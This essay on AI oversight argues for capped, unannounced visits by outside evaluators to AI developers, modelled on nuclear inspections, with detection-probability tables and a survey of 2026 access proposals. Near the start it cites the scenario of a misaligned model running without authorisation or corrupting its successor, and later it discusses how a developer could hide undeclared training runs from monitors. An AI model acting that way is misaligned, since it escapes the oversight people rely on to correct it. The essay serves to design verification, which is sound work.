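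Developers would be more reluctant to open their unreleased models, which rivals are keen to learn about. The argument for including them is that some of the most severe risks may arise while a model is in use inside the company, often long before release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. For example, a misaligned model might start running without authorisation or try to corrupt its successor. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs. During a surprise visit, evaluators could choose a model from the internal list and check that the monitors are on. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

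The case for surprise visits to offices is weaker. Evaluators would overhear a good deal of unrelated research, and choosing interviewees at random would protect against rehearsed answers better than arriving unannounced, so interviews can take place by appointment.

If the agreement covered too few places, the developer might be buying more chips and electricity than the listed halls could use. A worse sign would be a serious incident in a system that inspectors could not have reached on any visit.

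### What tools they may use

A developer has good reason to refuse an outside program, which could copy files or carry malware, but evaluators have as much reason to distrust a search run by the developer's staff, who could direct it at the wrong system. As a compromise, evaluators could write the search program and let the developer examine it beforehand. Both sides would record the program's fingerprint, a short number that is computed from the program's file and changes if anyone alters the file. On the day of the search, the evaluators would confirm the fingerprint and enter only the dates and systems they wanted to search.

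Anthropic's current arrangement with METR favours the developer on this point. Anthropic supplied METR's team with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Company equipment makes it harder to carry secrets out, but evaluators cannot easily tell whether it shows them everything. A power meter owned by the evaluators would provide a partial check, because a large training run uses electricity whether or not the developer records it in the log.

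EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If evaluators ran the same searches on every visit, they would notice when a category of records disappeared after a software update. They should also suspect their tools if the halls kept using more electricity than the logged work would require.

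### How much notice, and how often

A company can change its records in minutes, so waiting two hours to secure them would be too long. The sketch therefore has an automatic process save the job records, the list of running models and the list of people with access to the weights as soon as evaluators announce themselves. The evaluators enter within two hours, which gives the developer time to find escorts, clear unrelated work from screens and hide customers' data. A developer might object to letting outsiders trigger a process on its most sensitive systems at any moment. To ease that concern, it could keep the saved copy on its own premises, under a joint seal, until the evaluators arrived.

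A developer that misused the two hours would probably leave a pattern. If its power use fell soon after each request and recovered after each visit, evaluators would have good reason to ask what had stopped.

The range of 4 to 12 visits a year is a sensible starting point, although the argument over the number would differ from the one at centrifuge plants. Inspectors learn little from their tenth entry to a centrifuge hall that they didn't learn from the first, but an AI developer may have a new unreleased model at every visit, so the risk of exposing something valuable may not fall with repetition. Evaluators would answer that they come to see the new models. As at a centrifuge plant, setting a minimum and a longer-term average, here four and eight visits a year, would avoid revealing when the year's visits were over. If large runs still tended to start just after visits, the developer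 might have learned to predict the dates.

### Escorts, and what leaves the building

Escorts answer questions and keep visitors away from things they don't need to see. Escorts also learn what visitors check, as they do at a centrifuge plant, so evaluators should bring a random list of racks and models and name each one only when they are ready to check it.

A developer would also want the right to reject particular evaluators, such as one about to join a rival, just as states can reject particular IAEA inspectors. But few people understand these systems well. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, on the French technology site Clubic, that METR's team at Anthropic has six members. Two refusals would remove a third of that team. The parties could allow the developer one refusal a year without giving reasons and require evidence of a conflict of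 interest for any more. A developer that mostly refused the most experienced evaluators would probably be misusing the right.

Weights, source code and customers' data can stay in the building, but terms for publishing conclusions are harder to negotiate. According to Boero, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its conclusions, but EconoTimes reports that the company can still require redactions, as it did in METR's study of research speed. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods, their findings and the nature of their access.

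A routine check makes this dispute easier to settle, because the two sides can agree on the form of the statement before anyone knows the result. The statement would give the date, the places and systems checked, the number of samples, and how many matched the log. The developer could remove names and sizes but not the result, and the statement would record how many entries the developer had removed. Working notes would stay on site in a jointly sealed store, as drawings do at enrichment plants. Outsiders would learn little about the developer's research, but they would notice if it removed more entries every year.

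### Settling anomalies

Even an honest developer's log would contain mistakes. An engineer might mistype a name, or a run might crash and restart under a new number. Suppose evaluators check 200 jobs at each visit and one entry in 1,000 has an innocent error. Over eight visits a year, they would find one or two mismatches. Publishing every mismatch immediately would harm the developer over innocent errors, but keeping them all private could let it hide a real violation.

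A deadline helps with both problems. Evaluators would repeat the check and ask for an explanation the same day. If they were not satisfied, the developer would have 15 days to explain in writing. If the discrepancy was still unresolved, the evaluators would have to inform a government agency and include it in their next public statement. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed the same 15-day limit for reporting serious security incidents to an agency, in a policy framework that also includes civil penalties for false statements. Without such penalties, a developer could offer a new explanation for every discrepancy and face no consequences.

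The IAEA can take an unresolved dispute to its Board, but a private evaluator has no equivalent, so the agreement needs to name from the start the agency that will hear such disputes. The procedure would not be working if discrepancies stayed open for months or the developer gave the same excuse at every visit.

### Who is bound

Each developer would prefer its rivals to accept unannounced access first. The HSP dealt with this by getting all six technology holders to accept the same terms. The nearest AI equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose six signatories include Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It does not bind Chinese developers or any other company that has not signed.

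A developer and an evaluator can arrange a contract quickly and change it as they learn. This fits Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system and make sure the parties can close its gaps quickly when the political will appears. But a contract is also easy to end. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the sceptical blogger SE Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A law would be firmer, but it would take longer to pass and be harder to correct.

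Whichever form the parties choose would have to cover companies that rent out chips. Otherwise, a developer could move an undeclared run to a data hall that evaluators had no right to enter. The public statements would show whether one developer was receiving fewer visits than its rivals. If a developer withdrew while a discrepancy was unresolved, the withdrawal would attract more suspicion than the discrepancy.

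### A worked example

This example and its figures are hypothetical. Every morning, a developer locks a list in a sealed computer before its staff know whether evaluators will come that day. The list gives the site and number of chips for each training run above an agreed size, and the fingerprint of the weights for each model that staff are using. Evaluators arrive on random dates, open that morning's list and compare it with what they find. The formula for centrifuge entries gives the chance that at least one visit falls during an undeclared activity.

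| Undeclared activity lasts | 4 visits a year | 8 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 68% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 days | 5% | 10% | 15% |

Training a large model could plausibly take 90 days. Five days might be enough for a developer to adapt an existing model, or for its researchers to use a new one before its required review.

These chances of detection hold only if evaluators recognise every violation under way when they arrive. The evidence must first survive the two hours between the request and entry, so evaluators need records from before their request that the developer could not have edited.

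The evaluators also have to check racks that the undeclared run uses. Suppose it uses 10% of the developer's racks and the evaluators check 20 at random. They have an 88% chance of including at least one that the run uses, which lowers the chance of detection with four visits a year from 68% to 62%. If the run uses only 1% of the racks, 20 checks have an 18% chance of including one, and the chance of detection falls to 17%. In that case, the evaluators would have to check about 230 racks at each visit to have a 90% chance of including one. Searching the job records of every rack would be much quicker, so evaluators should use the physical checks mainly to test whether those records are true.

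The developer may also hide an undeclared run inside permitted work. It could list a run at 8,000 chips and give it 10,000, or divide one large run into many jobs below the reporting size. Evaluators could detect the first by counting the chips assigned to the run. To detect the second, they would need something like the material balance at an enrichment plant. If declared runs, customer services and recorded small experiments account for 80% of the computing, the developer has to explain the other 20%. A large run is easier to hide at a company that runs thousands of small experiments.

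To detect an undeclared model in use, evaluators need the records of the systems that answer staff requests. They can then identify every model that has replied and compare its fingerprint with the morning's list. A separate copy on a few researchers' machines could escape this check.

Adding visits is a poor way to catch short violations. Even a 50% chance of arriving during a five-day event would take 51 visits a year, or about one a week. It would help far more to require the developer to keep records for 90 days in a form it could not alter. Evaluators could then detect a five-day event on any visit within 95 days of its start. Four visits a year would give a 70% chance of finding it, and 12 would give a 97% chance. Each visit would take longer, because evaluators would have three months of records to search.

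### Access terms in late 2026

The European Union has the strongest legal power over access. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the company's information is not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline for providing access, so the company knows that the evaluation is coming. The Act sets no yearly limit on evaluations. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data it strictly needs, and delete them when it no longer needs them. The IAEA's model agreement protects operators in much the same way.

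The White House accord relies on voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page text calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. President Trump called the accord morally binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Neither account mentions unannounced visits or a cap on them, so each company and its auditor will presumably negotiate access themselves.

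Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trains its models and the finished models. Amodei cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Evaluators who already work on site would have no visits to announce, and a cap on visits would mean little for them.

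OpenAI's version seems narrower. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

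Proposals for AI audits mostly limit how long the audits last and how deep they go. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of assurance, and the two lowest don't depend on surprise. At the lowest level, an audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months, and auditors can query several versions of a model, read its written reasoning and switch off its safety filters. At the next level, an audit takes months and adds a partial view of the system's internals, extensive company documents, interviews and some continuous monitoring.

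A proposed American framework would require a government evaluation before each model release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the framework because the evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

| Arrangement or proposal | Unannounced access | Limit on access |
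|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, because the Commission sends a request with a deadline | No yearly number, but only data that the Commission needs |
| White House accord | None reported | None reported |
| Evaluators embedded under Amodei's proposal | Continuous presence instead of visits | No limit on visits |
| First two levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* | None | Length and depth of the audit |
| Proposed CAISI evaluation | No, because the release date sets the timing | A deadline for the evaluator |

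None of these combines surprise with a cap on visits. Anthropic has offered something broader than capped visits, and the Commission can make formal requests backed by fines. But evaluators who examine a model at an agreed time still depend on the developer to tell them it exists. Embedded evaluators are better placed to discover an undeclared model, if their accounts on the company's systems let them see it.

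### Leaks, cost and capture

Developers' most serious objection is that an evaluator might help someone steal the weights. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states, and calls for developers to guard against insider threats too. A visiting evaluator is in effect a temporary insider. The visits in the worked example do not require anyone to handle the weights, because the developer's own computers can calculate a model's fingerprint. Three evaluators making eight two-day visits would spend 48 person-days a year on site, while six full-time embedded evaluators would spend about 1,300. Time is only a rough guide to the risk, since a thief might need just an hour. Still, a company that has accepted embedded evaluators would have little basis for rejecting capped visits as too dangerous.

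The visits themselves would not cost much. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading developers, so the same schedule at all of them would take 240 person-days a year, or about one full-time job, not counting travel and preparation. Baker's rough calculations suggest that the direct costs of inspecting large AI data centres would be below or close to what states accepted for nuclear inspections. Developers would probably spend more on reliable logs than on receiving visitors. The main shortage is of people who can recognise a disguised training run, and SE Gyges considers METR too small for the role that Amodei gives it.

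Inspectors can also grow too close to the company they inspect. The blogger SE Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest.

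Capped visits reduce this problem somewhat, because an evaluator who comes eight times a year forms fewer friendships with staff than one who is there every day. Checking a log against a rack of chips also leaves less room for leniency than assessing overall risk. It still matters how evaluators are chosen and paid. The open letter on embedded evaluators calls for several organisations at each developer, none with other significant business with it, and rules out payment that depends on the findings. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's framework would have evaluators rated and assigned to companies, so that developers can't choose the most lenient. An auditor's commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The auditor has a commercial interest in such rules,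 but the risk of undercutting is real, especially when six companies have to hire auditors by the same date.

### False assurance, and the case for continuous access

A successful visit establishes that the log matched what evaluators checked, not that the company's models are safe, but customers might conclude that they are if the company advertised eight successful visits. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Visits to declared places also reveal little about undeclared ones, as the IAEA learned in Iraq.

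Evaluators could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by publishing what each visit covered and an estimate of how likely the year's visits were to find a violation of a given size. Lawmakers can also make sure that a good inspection record does not by itself protect a developer from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's similar view about compliance with AI legislation.

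The most persuasive objection is that rare visits are outdated for a business that already records nearly everything electronically. Continuous logging can capture a five-day event that 12 visits would probably miss. Evaluators who work in the building can follow up a suspicion the same day, and they see how staff behave when nobody is preparing for an inspection. If a developer is willing to grant such access, capped visits would be a poor substitute.

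Capped unannounced visits could still be a useful addition. At Georges Besse II, inspectors receive data continuously and have kept their unannounced entries to confirm that the data are true. At an AI developer, a second evaluator could arrive unannounced to confirm that the logs are true and that the embedded team is getting an accurate view of the company's systems. A few visits a year would probably be enough if the records lasted from one visit to the next.

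Capped visits make the most sense between parties that have little trust in each other. The last step in the plan Amodei set out in September is coordination with authoritarian governments, and he acknowledges that verifying compliance would be a challenge. Neither an American nor a Chinese developer is likely to give an evaluator from the other country a desk and an employee's account, but either might accept a few short, escorted visits to halls of chips by people who leave with a one-page statement.
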